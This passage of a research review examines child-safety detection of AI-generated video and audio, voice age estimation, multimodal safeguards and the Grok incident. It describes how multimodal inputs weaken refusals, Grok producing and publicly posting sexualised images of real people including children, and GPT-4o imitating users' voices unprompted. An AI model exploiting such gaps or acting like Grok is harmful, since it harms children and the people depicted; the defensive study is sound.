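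Analysing motion didn't reliably help either. The best detector in Shykula and colleagues' test scored 32 frames separately and averaged the results, and it beat both of the detectors that analyse frames together. Liang and colleagues gave five detectors four evenly spaced frames and four consecutive ones from the moment of greatest change, instead of eight evenly spaced frames, but the average score rose by only about 0.01. The detectors' main problem was evidently that they couldn't recognise the signs of AI generation, even in better-chosen frames.

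Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study could often tell AI-generated videos from real ones. They recognised 53% of the AI-generated videos, which Shykula and colleagues describe as close to chance, but they called only 24% of the real videos fake. However, they recognised just 25% of one model's clips, about the same as the rate at which they doubted real videos. Those clips were among the easier ones for several software detectors. People and software evidently rely on different cues, so investigators have good reason to use both.

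The scores also don't show how little these tools could do in an investigation. When Liang and colleagues set each of the seven detectors to wrongly flag 5% of real videos, the detectors found on average only about 3% to 8% of the fakes, depending on which model generated them. Suppose police have 1,000 abusive videos, of which 50 are AI-generated. At that setting, a detector that found 6% of the fakes would flag three of them, but it would also label about 48 recordings of real abuse as AI-generated.

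A detector can also score well by relying on an accidental clue. One detector in the study, a language model trained to judge videos, was right about 69% of the time when given 16 frames from each video with their timestamps. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers, its accuracy fell to 54%, even though the frames were the same. It had apparently learned that videos ending at exactly five seconds tend to be fake, a pattern in its training data unrelated to what the videos show.

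Liang and colleagues also found that detectors based on language models caught 71% of clips that one video model had made from text alone, but only 43% when it also received a real photograph as the first frame. Older kinds of detector showed the opposite pattern. The difference matters because a fake video of a particular child often starts from such a photograph. When the researchers simulated the processing that videos undergo as people repost them, the share of fakes that the language-model detectors caught fell from 46% to 1.4%. A detector that works on a file from a suspect's computer may therefore fail on a copy from social media.

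Neither test included abuse material or focused on children, and neither compared video with still images. The tests show that current detectors are unreliable on ordinary video, but not how the detectors would perform on the videos that hotlines receive. A hotline could test them on those videos without letting any files leave its premises. It would need to know each video's origin from other evidence, such as the identity of the victim, because otherwise the test would only measure how often the software's results matched its analysts' judgments.

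### What closed video services check

A company that runs its own video generator already knows that the clips it produces are AI-generated. It has the user's request, any uploaded photograph and the finished file. Checking every frame is more practical than on a social media platform, because clips are usually short and generating one takes far more computing than scanning it. The open models in Shykula and colleagues' test took between three and 33 minutes to make five seconds of video on one high-end processor.

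OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, a video model launched in September 2025, describes several layers of checks. At launch, the company restricted uploads of videos and of photographs showing realistic people, and it applied stricter thresholds to content involving minors. Classifiers checked the request, frames from the finished video and a transcript of its audio. The upload restriction protects a girl whose classmates have her photograph, because the service won't make a video from it, but it also stops a parent from animating a family photo.

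A service might block a video of adults at a sexual-content score of 0.8 but apply a stricter threshold of 0.3 to a video that includes a child. This works only if the software detects the child, so the service could apply the stricter threshold whenever any frame suggests that someone is under 18.

Published error rates are scarce. The Sora 2 system card reports that, in tests with requests people wrote to provoke failures, the safeguards prevented about 96% of sexual content involving adults and wrongly blocked about 4% of acceptable requests. It gives no rate for content involving minors. The stricter thresholds for that content should let through less than the roughly 4% missed for adults, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

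Runway publishes less. According to McDowell, the company tests its models across text, images, video and audio as far as the law allows. It scans all user uploads for known and new abuse material, and uses other classifiers to detect attempts to create such material. Staff review everything the systems flag, and users who break the rules permanently lose their accounts. The company gives no error rates for any of these checks.

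Liang and colleagues' study provides limited outside evidence of how such filters behave. The four open models produced every requested clip. The five closed services produced 8,736 of 9,150 because their filters rejected some requests. The requests concerned wars, accidents and other public events, so the 4.5% shortfall shows that the filters were active but doesn't measure how well they protect children.

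Outsiders have no established way to check automatically whether a video model can produce abuse material. Kale and colleagues call the assessment of text-to-video models "broadly unexplored". Testers face the same legal limits as with image models, but testing video takes far more computing time. Shykula and colleagues needed about 440 hours of processor time to make 1,626 five-second clips with open models. At that rate, the 3,000 attempts needed to put an upper limit of 0.1% on how often a model produces a stand-in concept would take more than 800 hours. A tester would have to repeat the work for clips that start from a photograph, and again after fine-tuning if the model is open. Methods that examine a model's internal activity without producing any video could avoid much of this computing time and the legal risk, but researchers have so far developed them mainly for still-image models.

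## How can harmful generated audio be detected?

Companies can find harmful words in speech fairly well by transcribing it and running text filters on the transcript. They are much worse at detecting harm that depends on the sound itself, such as a sexualised recording in a child's voice or an adult who disguises his voice to talk to children. Software can't yet reliably judge from sound alone how old a speaker is or whether a voice is real.

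### Four cases and the evidence for each

A synthetic child's voice need not imitate a real person's. The IWF calls AI-generated abuse material with an audio component an emerging concern, less widespread than images and videos, and reports early signs of demand among offenders. Its analysts have examined such material, but how much exists is unknown. The IWF doesn't usually assess reports of audio alone, because it can only categorise photographs and images that look like photographs, so recordings without pictures would rarely appear in its statistics even if they were common.

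IWF analysts have seen abusive videos that appeared to have a cloned voiceover, but they can't confirm that a voice imitates a particular child if they have never heard that child speak. Clones can also deceive a child's family. In June 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a phone call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying for help, and a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. The account is plausible, but there is no public forensic analysis of the call, and a frightened parent could mistake a stranger's crying for her child's.

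The evidence is weaker for adults who alter their voices live to pass as children. The World Economic Forum's *Real-time deepfakes are rewriting the rules of child safety*, published in April 2026, presents this as a growing practice on gaming platforms. Biometric Update's *Synthetic voice attacks challenge trust across platforms and systems* identifies its author as Ben Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender. His company sells deepfake detection, which the article urges platforms to adopt. While his children played Roblox, Colman heard voices that he took to be adults using AI to sound like children. He judged by their odd rhythm and flat emotion, and he offers no recording or test. The article also cites the surge in NCMEC's AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, but most of those reports came from Amazon's scans of training data.

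A court case provides better evidence that a disguised voice can help an offender deceive teenagers. In January 2026 a judge in Lewes, England, jailed a 34-year-old man who had used a voice-changing app to pose as a teenage girl and had pressured teenage girls and young women into sending him sexual images, as le Duc reported in *TikTok pervert jailed for catfishing teenage girls and young women* (2026). The court heard the altered recordings, and the judge remarked on how well they convinced the victims that they were dealing with a female. But the police account doesn't mention AI or establish that he altered his voice during live conversations.

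The evidence is strongest for voice assistants that speak with children, because researchers can lawfully test them and repeat the tests. This evidence shows how the assistants fail, but not how often those failures harm children.

### How moderation software processes speech

A full check of a recording or call has four steps:

1. Software finds the stretches of speech and labels who spoke when, which engineers call diarisation.
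2. A speech recogniser turns each stretch into text.
3. A text classifier scores the words, ideally across the whole conversation.
4. Other classifiers score the sound for such things as the speaker's apparent age, crying, or signs that software made the voice.

Until about 2024, voice products built on language models transcribed speech and passed only the text to the model, and many still do, according to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026).

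Text safeguards work reasonably well when the harm is in the words. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same openly harmful requests in writing and in speech, and the models refused about as often in both. Newer models take in sound directly, so they can refuse without a transcript, but a company can still check one as a second safeguard.

Speech recognisers trained on adults transcribe children's speech substantially less accurately, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *ChildVox*, a set of tests on children's sounds. Children's voices are higher and more variable, and young children pronounce many words differently. Suppose a recogniser gets 95% of an adult's words right but only 80% of a child's. If errors are independent, it transcribes a five-word phrase correctly 77% of the time for the adult and 33% of the time for the child. A filter that checks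 the transcript would probably still catch an adult who repeatedly asked a child to keep a secret, but it could easily miss a child who tried only once to say that something was wrong.

A classifier can avoid transcription errors by analyzing the sound directly. Roblox released the code for such a voice-chat classifier in 2024. But a moderator who reviews an alert then has to listen to the clip, which takes longer than reading a line of text and reveals more of the speakers' private lives.

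### What a transcript leaves out

"How do I use a power drill to make holes in the wall?" is a harmless question from an adult but calls for a different answer when a six-year-old asks it, even though the transcripts are identical. Wang and colleagues tested models on 400 requests of this kind in English and Chinese, spoken in synthetic children's voices. A model passed if it acknowledged that the speaker was a child and then either declined or gave a warning. The researchers told every model beforehand that the right answer might depend on who was speaking.

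| Model | Answered as if to an adult | Took account of the child's voice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Best text model, told in writing that the speaker is a child | 7.5% | 92.5% |

The last row shows that leading text models can answer a child appropriately when they have information that the user is a child. Human annotators identified the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked, and the leading audio models could usually identify such cues when asked directly. The main problem was that the audio models didn't use those cues when composing an answer.

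All the children's voices in this test were synthetic, so real children might get different results. A related test used both synthetic and human recordings in which an adult asked about something unsuitable for children while a child was audible in the background. The models took account of the child in 21.6% of cases with human recordings and 19.2% with synthetic ones. This similarity makes it less likely that artificial voices explain the failures. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

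The results suggest an inexpensive improvement. A developer could run a separate classifier that adds a written note to the assistant's instructions when it detects a child's voice. If the classifier is accurate, the assistant would then have the easier task in the last row of the table.

Transcripts also leave out sounds that aren't words. Feng and colleagues tested six models on ten kinds of sound recorded around children, including crying, whimpering, giggling and shouting. The best model scored 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed sounds and false alarms. Software that raised an alarm whenever it detected distress would therefore often react to children playing. The models were even worse at identifying why a baby was crying. The best score for sorting cries into hunger, loneliness and discomfort was 0.33, about what guessing would achieve.

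Tone matters too, because a sentence can be a joke or a threat depending on how someone says it. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sets out a way to measure how much the sound adds, in which an audio model judges the safety of a spoken conversation from the recording alone, the transcript alone, and both. If the judgements from the transcript alone were as good as those that used the recording, a company could avoid the expense and intrusion of analysing the audio.

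### How well can software estimate age from a voice?

Services could use an age estimate to give a child safer answers, to keep adults out of a children's voice channel, or to flag a sexual recording for review. Stewart and colleagues tested general-purpose audio models on recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to 11. They asked each model three times whether the speaker was over 13, so every "yes" was wrong. These are the shares of valid answers that were wrong:

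| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5 to 10, scripted, about 6 seconds | 3.6% | No comparable result | 23.8% |
| Ages 5 to 10, spontaneous, about 6 seconds | 9.5% | No comparable result | 39.5% |
| Ages 8 to 11, spontaneous, about 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8 to 11, spontaneous, about 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

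Longer recordings improved all three models' age estimates, which is a problem for services that want to choose safeguards from a child's first few words. The researchers also tested nine conditions, including classroom and coffee-shop background noise, and found no statistically reliable change in the models' average age estimates.

When the researchers gave Gemini and GPT-4o transcripts of the 30-second recordings instead of the audio, each model judged the children to be over 13 about 52% of the time. With the audio, the figures were 11.6% for Gemini and 2.5% for GPT-4o. A service that transcribes speech first therefore loses much of the evidence that it is talking to a child.

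Even a small error rate is serious if a child can retry. Across the nine noise conditions, Gemini was wrong in 6.1% of its answers, but it answered up to 27 times for each child. If the answers had been independent, about 82% of the children would have passed as over 13 at least once. The actual figure was 68%, because the errors were concentrated among certain children. A service can limit retries, or treat a user as a child until several checks agree.

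Asking the model two questions can also reduce errors. Stewart and colleagues counted a child as over 13 only if the model both classified the child as over 13 and estimated an age of 13 or more. This rule brought the error rate below 3% in 10 of 12 combinations of model and recordings. It worked because the two answers often disagreed. On one set of clips, Nemotron classified the speaker as over 13 in 39.5% of its answers but estimated an age over 13 in only 8.9%. Even with the rule, 23.6% of the children in the hardest set passed as over 13 at least once in three attempts with Nemotron.

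Published error rates can also leave out cases where a model doesn't answer. GPT-4o's 42.5% error rate, for example, excludes refusals and technical errors. The rate would fall to 14.7% if a product treated everyone the model gave no answer for as a child, and rise to 80.1% if it treated them as adults. For child protection, the sensible default is to treat these users as children, though some adults would then have to prove their age.

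Some failures came from software faults and model changes rather than from the models' ability to analyze voices. A fault in a software library scrambled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which then confidently described mature adult voices and estimated an average age of 36.8. The children's true average was 7.4. No error message appeared, and the researchers spent months looking for the cause. OpenAI also replaced its model during the study, and the new one refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or 18. A company therefore needs to test its whole system with recordings of speakers whose ages are known, and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes something.

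The study included no teenagers or adults, so it can't show whether the models separate children from adults. A model that answered "no" to every question would have had a perfect score. The study also left out software built specifically to estimate age, which can do much better on narrow tasks. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to give a child's age in years. The classifiers were right for 97% of recordings in a collection of American children aged 6 to 11, and for 86% in a British collection covering ages 4 to 14.

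The 97% is probably too high. The American collection has 5,180 recordings of only 76 children, an average of 68 each, and Sinha and colleagues don't report making sure that no child appeared in both the training set and the test set. If some did, the classifier could have learned to recognise individual voices instead of signs of age. These collections contain no adults either.

People can estimate children's ages from very little speech. In a 2018 study that Stewart and colleagues cite, listeners who heard isolated syllables from speakers aged 5 to 18 were wrong by about 1.8 years on average. Speech evidently contains enough information for a rough estimate, and better software may be able to use it. For now, companies have more reason to trust age estimates based on faces. An Australian government-funded trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*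 (2025), found that the best facial systems had average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years. It described voice analysis as promising but less developed and in need of further validation.

Age estimation can also make live impersonation worse. If an adult's altered voice convincingly imitates a child's, an accurate estimator will classify the speaker as a child, and a service relying on it might let the adult into a space reserved for children. The service would also need to check whether the voice is real.

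### How well can software recognise a synthetic voice?

A synthetic-speech detector looks for traces that generation leaves in the sound, such as unnaturally regular pitch, missing breaths, or fine patterns that people can't hear. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

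Detectors work best on the kinds of fake they were trained on. In ASVspoof 2021, an international competition, the best system had an equal error rate of 1.3% on speech sent through telephone systems. In another part of the competition, which used compressed audio and more than 100 ways of generating or altering speech, the best rate was 15.6%. Generators and detectors have both improved since, but unfamiliar kinds of fake are still hard to detect, as the poor results of open-source audio detectors in Chandra and colleagues' test showed.

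One response is to train detectors on far more varied fakes. In *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled over three million fake clips, totalling more than 3,000 hours, from 40 speech tools because many earlier collections were too small and uniform to prepare detectors for unfamiliar fakes. Even a sample of 40 tools will become dated, so detectors also need to be tested on generators left out of their training.

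*Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) tests detectors on voices that software generates from a photograph of a face. Its 15,144 clips come in clean, noisy and denoised versions. The researchers kept 1,400 clips from a different generator out of training. The denoised version is particularly relevant to live calls, because calling apps often suppress background noise and compress the voice. Both processes can erase the traces a detector relies on or add artificial patterns to a real voice.

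A detector can also be built to detect fakes of one person's voice. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) describes a dataset for this purpose, with an average of about 40 hours of real speech from each of ten Chinese public figures. The approach may suit a politician, but hardly any child has 40 hours of public recordings, and collecting them would invade the child's privacy. Children's voices also change markedly as they grow. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) improved software that checks whether two recordings come from the same child. Their methods cut the equal error rate by 19.4% when the recordings were a year apart, but by only 6.1% when they were three years apart. An investigator who suspects a clone would therefore want a recording of the child from about the same time as the one the offender used.

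The collections that include celebrities and public figures contain mostly adult speech. Detection results on these collections may not hold for children, whose real voices vary more and could be flagged as unusual by a detector trained on adult speech.

Detectors of generated audio, like scans of messages and images, raise many false alarms when the cases they look for are rare. If adults were using software to sound like children in 100 out of a million voice conversations on a gaming platform, a detector that was right 95% of the time would raise more than 500 false alarms for every correct one.

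Even a correct detection wouldn't prove bad intent. Some players change their voices for fun, some girls and women do so to avoid harassment, and some people with speech disabilities talk through a synthetic voice. A platform could use the detector more safely as one signal among several. If a user whose verified age is 40 speaks to children in a child's voice and asks them to move to another app, a moderator has good reason to look. The platform wouldn't need to determine whether the voice is synthetic before stopping the contact.

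### Why audio has no equivalent of the image hash lists

Software can recognise a known recording quite easily. Apps that identify songs use a method of this kind:

1. Convert the sound into a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment.
2. Keep only the strongest points, which usually survive noise and compression.
3. Record pairs of nearby points as two pitches and the time between them.
4. Report a match if many pairs from the new recording appear in a known one in the same order and with the same spacing.

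An exact hash such as MD5 also works on audio files, but a list of hashes to match against is hard to build because someone with legal authority has to listen to each recording and confirm that it is abusive. The IWF can't categorise audio without pictures, and audio alone falls outside the main definitions of CSAM in the United States and Britain. There doesn't appear to be a widely used shared list for abusive audio like those for images and video.

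Such a list could find further copies of a sexual recording that classmates had made with a girl's cloned voice. It could also recognise the soundtrack of a known abuse video after someone had altered the pictures, and hotlines already have lawful access to those soundtracks. But it would not help with live calls, and it would miss a newly generated recording of the same words in the same voice, because the timing and pitch would differ.

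Hotlines that list specific recordings take a less ambitious but much less intrusive approach than listing victims' voices. A list of voices would be a database of children's biometric data, and it would produce more errors as the children grew up.

### What privacy rules mean for live calls

Live voice chat is harder to monitor lawfully than posts or uploaded files. US federal law generally allows a call to be recorded if one participant consents, but California and about ten other states require everyone's consent. Federal law also restricts random monitoring by companies that provide voice communication to the public, except to check service quality. Platforms therefore usually ask users to agree to monitoring before they join voice chat. That consent protects the company less when the user is a child who can't understand the terms.

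Analysing a voice can trigger further rules. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, meaning a description of a voice that can identify someone. Software that estimates only an age group and keeps nothing is easier to justify than software that recognises individuals. Federal privacy rules treat a recording of a child under 13 as personal information, which companies generally need a parent's permission to collect. An exception covers spoken requests if the company uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately. The exception would not cover a company that kept recordings to train an age estimator.

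In Europe, rules on confidential communications generally require the users' consent, and the exception for scanning private messages originally left out audio.

Companies can also keep recordings without meaning to. Stewart and colleagues sent children's speech to an outside service for analysis and later found that the service stored every clip by default. They had the clips deleted and told the organisation that had supplied one of the speech collections. A child-safety team that buys an age estimator could make the same mistake with its own users' voices.

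Processing speech on the user's device, as a service can do with text messages, reduces these risks. Another option is to keep only the last minute or so of audio and upload it if someone makes a report. In 2023, Microsoft introduced a feature like this on Xbox that lets players save a 60-second clip as evidence. This gives moderators the actual audio without collecting other conversations. But it depends on a player noticing the problem, and a child being groomed may think of the adult as a friend.

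### What voice providers can do before the sound exists

A company that turns text into speech can check for harmful content more easily than a platform that carries calls, because it receives the exact words before anyone hears them. It can run its text filters without a transcript and apply stricter limits when the user has selected a young voice. A company that converts one voice into another receives only speech, so it has to transcribe the speech first and work with any errors in the transcript.

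Offering only preset voices prevents users from cloning a particular child. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, after finding in tests that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. The company added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice and stops the reply if they differ. According to OpenAI, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, and about 4% of its alerts in English were wrong. This is much easier than general voice detection because the company knows which voice to expect.

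Companies that sell voice cloning need to check that the speaker consents. Having the speaker read out a new sentence and comparing that voice with the sample is a stronger check than having the customer tick a box. In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports examined six cloning services and found that four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. The stronger check would protect a girl whose classmates had taken her voice from a video she posted. It protects less well against someone at home who can pressure a child into reading the sentence, so a parent's permission isn't a complete safeguard either.

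A provider could refuse to produce child voices at all, but some do offer them. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested how audio models respond to children and found 11 realistic child voices in the commercial speech system it used, after excluding cartoonish ones. Such voices are useful for audiobooks and language lessons, and a child who can't speak may want a communication device that sounds like someone of the same age. A small set of preset child voices with strict text filters would preserve most of these uses. There is a stronger case for refusing to clone real children's voices, with reviewed exceptions for patients who are losing their speech.

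OpenAI checks only the words in Sora 2 soundtracks. A video service can go further and mute speech whenever a child appears on screen. This would also remove the speech from a harmless school film, though a teacher could still add an adult's narration.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices only | Clones of a particular child | Harmful words in a preset voice |
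| Consent check with a new sentence | Clones made from recordings found online | Children pressured into taking part |
| No child voices | Most synthetic child speech from that service | Adult voices used for deception |
| Text filter before speech | Sexual or threatening scripts | Words that are harmful only in context |
| Muting children in generated video | Harmful dialogue in a child's voice | Harmful pictures |

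The text filter inconveniences legitimate users least, and a provider can test it lawfully in most countries. Preset voices or a real consent check add protection that no text filter can give, because a cloned voice can deceive a family with ordinary words. All five measures depend on a company running the model. When someone runs an open-weight voice model on a private computer, protection depends on the platform or phone network that carries the sound, and on the people who hear it. A family can agree on a private question to ask if a relative calls in distress, and can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, which works however good the imitation is.

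## Does safety in one modality carry over when a model handles several?

Safety training carries over only partly from one modality to another. *VoxSafeBench* found that models refuse openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in writing. Protection is weaker when part of the meaning is in a picture, or when two inputs are harmless separately but harmful together. Products that combine several tools create further gaps, because each safeguard may check only part of what a user is doing. In the largest known failure of this kind, around the start of 2026, the chatbot Grok turned photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images and posted them publicly.

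### How one model processes words, pictures and sound

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A multimodal model turns pictures and sound into vectors of the same kind. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers often study, divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide. An image encoder describes each square as a vector, and a small network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the user's words as one sequence. Qwen2-Audio does something similar with speech, using about one vector for every 40 milliseconds, or 250 for a ten-second message.

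Developers train a model's image and text parts together on captioned pictures and questions about them, until a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have similar effects inside the model. That similarity may be enough for the model to describe a picture correctly but not enough to make it refuse a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in the models' internal numbers. Harmful written requests moved the numbers in that direction, and when the researchers moved them that way artificially, the models refused harmless requests too. A picture with the same meaning as a harmful written request may not move the numbers as far. Zou and colleagues (2025) found that adding an image tended to shift a model's internal state towards the one it had for safe requests.

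Training a model to process images can also weaken refusals it has already learned. Zong and colleagues (2024) found this in open models and largely restored the refusals by fine-tuning the models on 2,000 images with safe answers.

Training on text alone can help too. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used only text to make several models unlearn harmful answers. Deliberate attempts to get such answers then succeeded less than 8% of the time, whether or not the prompts included pictures. Adding pictures to the training didn't improve safety further and took up to six times as much computing. This is encouraging for child protection, where lawful training examples are much easier to obtain in text than in images. However, the experiments used small open models and covered general harms, so developers can't assume the same result for child exploitation.

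### When two harmless inputs are harmful together

Suppose a young child photographs a bowl of brightly coloured dishwasher tablets and asks an assistant how many she can eat. Separate image and text filters would pass this, because the photograph shows an ordinary household product and the question is about food. A system has to consider both together to recognise the danger. Stricter filters wouldn't help much, because they would mostly block ordinary photographs and questions.

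Siyin Wang and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of failure with a benchmark called SIUO ("Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output"). They wrote 167 cases that each pair a harmless picture with a harmless text, in nine areas including self-harm, dangerous behaviour and privacy. GPT-4V, the highest-scoring of the 15 models they tested, answered safely in 89 cases, or 53%, but only 39 of its answers were both safe and useful. The next two models answered safely in 52% and 51% of cases. With so few cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the results show that all three models failed often but not which was safest.

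In MMSafeAware, a 2025 benchmark of 1,500 image-text pairs, GPT-4V judged 36% of the unsafe pairs safe and 60% of the harmless pairs unsafe. More caution alone wouldn't fix this, because a more cautious version might have missed fewer unsafe pairs but would have rejected even more harmless ones. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4V and probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### Is a model equally safe in every form?

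*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) measures whether a model's safety depends on the form in which a harmful request arrives. Researchers converted 972 requests into 24 versions each, using text, images, video, audio and combinations of them, for a total of 23,328 tests. They scored only the cases in which a model understood the input, because a model that can't make out a recording may appear safe just because its answer is useless. A second score measures how evenly a model performs across the 24 versions. Developers need both scores, because a model that is equally unsafe in every version would still score perfectly on consistency.

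The researchers tested ten models, six open and four closed. Only three scored above 0.6 out of 1 on both measures, and the best scored about 0.8. Some models scored as low as 0.14 on particular kinds of input, and protection tended to weaken when the input combined sound and pictures. A model that gets better at understanding speech or video may become easier to misuse at first, because it can act on harmful requests it previously misunderstood. Developers need to repeat their safety tests after such an improvement, even if they haven't changed the safety training.

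A newer benchmark, *MCBench* (2026), covers models that process images, audio and speech together. Its paper distinguishes it from Omni-SafetyBench, which it treats as a test of whether models refuse explicitly harmful requests from people trying to misuse them. The paper also presents MCBench as the first comprehensive safety benchmark for such models, which is hard to reconcile with Omni-SafetyBench's tests of sound and video the year before.

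Little of this research concerns children. Child safety isn't one of SIUO's nine areas, and Omni-SafetyBench doesn't score it separately. The tests with children's voices in *VoxSafeBench* are an exception. Researchers could lawfully do more, because many dangerous combinations, such as the question about dishwasher tablets, involve no abuse material.

### One safety model or a filter for each modality?

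A service that handles text, images, video and audio can receive them in 11 combinations: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together. Separate filters check each part but not the combination. A joint safety model processes all the parts at once, so it can judge what they mean together.

Current joint models don't cover every modality or protect them all equally well. Meta's Llama Guard 4 covers child exploitation in both text and images but doesn't process audio. According to Meta's model card, it caught 69% of harmful English text in the company's tests but only 41% of harmful inputs that included a single image. It wrongly flagged 11% of harmless English text and 9% of harmless single-image inputs. The card gives no separate figures for child exploitation. Coverage can also differ by category. When OpenAI released its omni-moderation tool, the category for minors worked only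 on text. A company that buys a "multimodal" filter therefore needs to check each category for each modality.

| | Separate filters | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Each modality on its own | Combinations of the modalities it was trained on |
| Cost | Usually low, because each filter can be small | Usually higher, because a larger model has to process every part |
| Typical failure | Every part looks harmless, so the whole request passes | One weakness can affect several modalities |
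| Updates | Developers can replace one filter at a time | Developers have to retest every modality |

A service can use less computing by running the joint model selectively. Suppose a text filter uses one unit of computing per message and a joint model uses 50. Running the joint model on a million messages would use 50 million units. If only 100,000 of the messages include a picture or recording, running the text filter on everything and the joint model on those 100,000 would use six million.

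Verma and colleagues (2025) propose a joint filter called OmniGuard that needs less computation. It uses a small classifier to detect harmful requests from the numbers a multimodal model has already calculated while processing them. In their tests, it was about 120 times as fast as the next fastest method. Only a company with access to the model's internal numbers can use this design, and if the model interprets a picture incorrectly, the filter may misclassify it too.

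Separate filters can also work together if they share their results. An image classifier might detect that an uploaded photograph shows a real child, and a text classifier might detect a request to change the person's clothing. Neither result alone would justify a refusal, because parents edit family photographs and clothing shops edit pictures of adult models, but a simple rule could block the combination. Developers have to think of each rule in advance, so this approach suits a few grave and predictable dangers, while a joint model is better suited to combinations nobody predicted. Both designs still need hash matching, which identifies known files far more reliably than a model can.

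Gaps also appear when one model passes work to another. When a user asks a chatbot for a picture, the chatbot often writes an instruction for a separate image model. If the image model's filter receives only that instruction, the filter won't have an earlier message in which the user said the person to be pictured was a 13-year-old classmate. The service can prevent this by checking the whole conversation before it generates a picture, or by passing along a warning that the request concerns a minor.

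### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owned the social network X at the time. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake picture normally has to find a photograph, take it to an editing tool and post the result, and a safeguard can act at each step. Grok's public account on X combined these steps, because it could alter photographs at users' request and posted the results publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European nonprofit, reports that 95% of the posts mentioning the account were replies to other people's posts, and that simple requests were enough, so users had no safeguard to get round.

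Use rose sharply after Musk shared images made with the feature on 31 December 2025. In the nine days from then to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. Three groups estimated how many images were sexualised or showed children:

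| Source | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model found women and another found sexual content, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted labelling, scaled up to about 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children |
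| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Automated analysis, including an AI model's estimate of age | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, whatever they wore |

The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on only 101 images in the sample, which scale up to 23,338 according to the figures reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, therefore overstates the finding by writing that users generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The center also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, some of which might not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Even so, the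 estimate implies that one feature produced thousands of sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

Hotline evidence is much more limited. IWF analysts found 16 images that an offender had posted on a dark web forum in January 2026 and attributed to Grok's image tool. Three were criminal under British law and another eight fell into the "exploitative" category, but the IWF couldn't verify where any of them came from. Most users of such forums appeared reluctant to use Grok because they thought a mainstream service could identify them. Many people nonetheless made their requests to Grok in public.

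The company restricted the feature in stages. Around 8 January, it limited image generation on X to paying users. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards, so the change mainly narrowed access. On 14 January, the company announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. AI Forensics found that by then the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10%. The company could evidently block most of these edits within days, which suggests that it could have done so before launch.

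Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions on X didn't extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Of the 101 sampled images of children that users had already made, 29 were still public on X on 15 January. A service that both generates and publishes pictures therefore has to remove existing images as well as block new requests.

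### What regulators had decided by December 2026

The split between X and Grok's other products also complicated enforcement. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, an AI-generated image that a user shares on a social network counts as user-generated content, just like a photograph. But the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't generate pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, and later that month it announced an audit of how X and Grok behaved.

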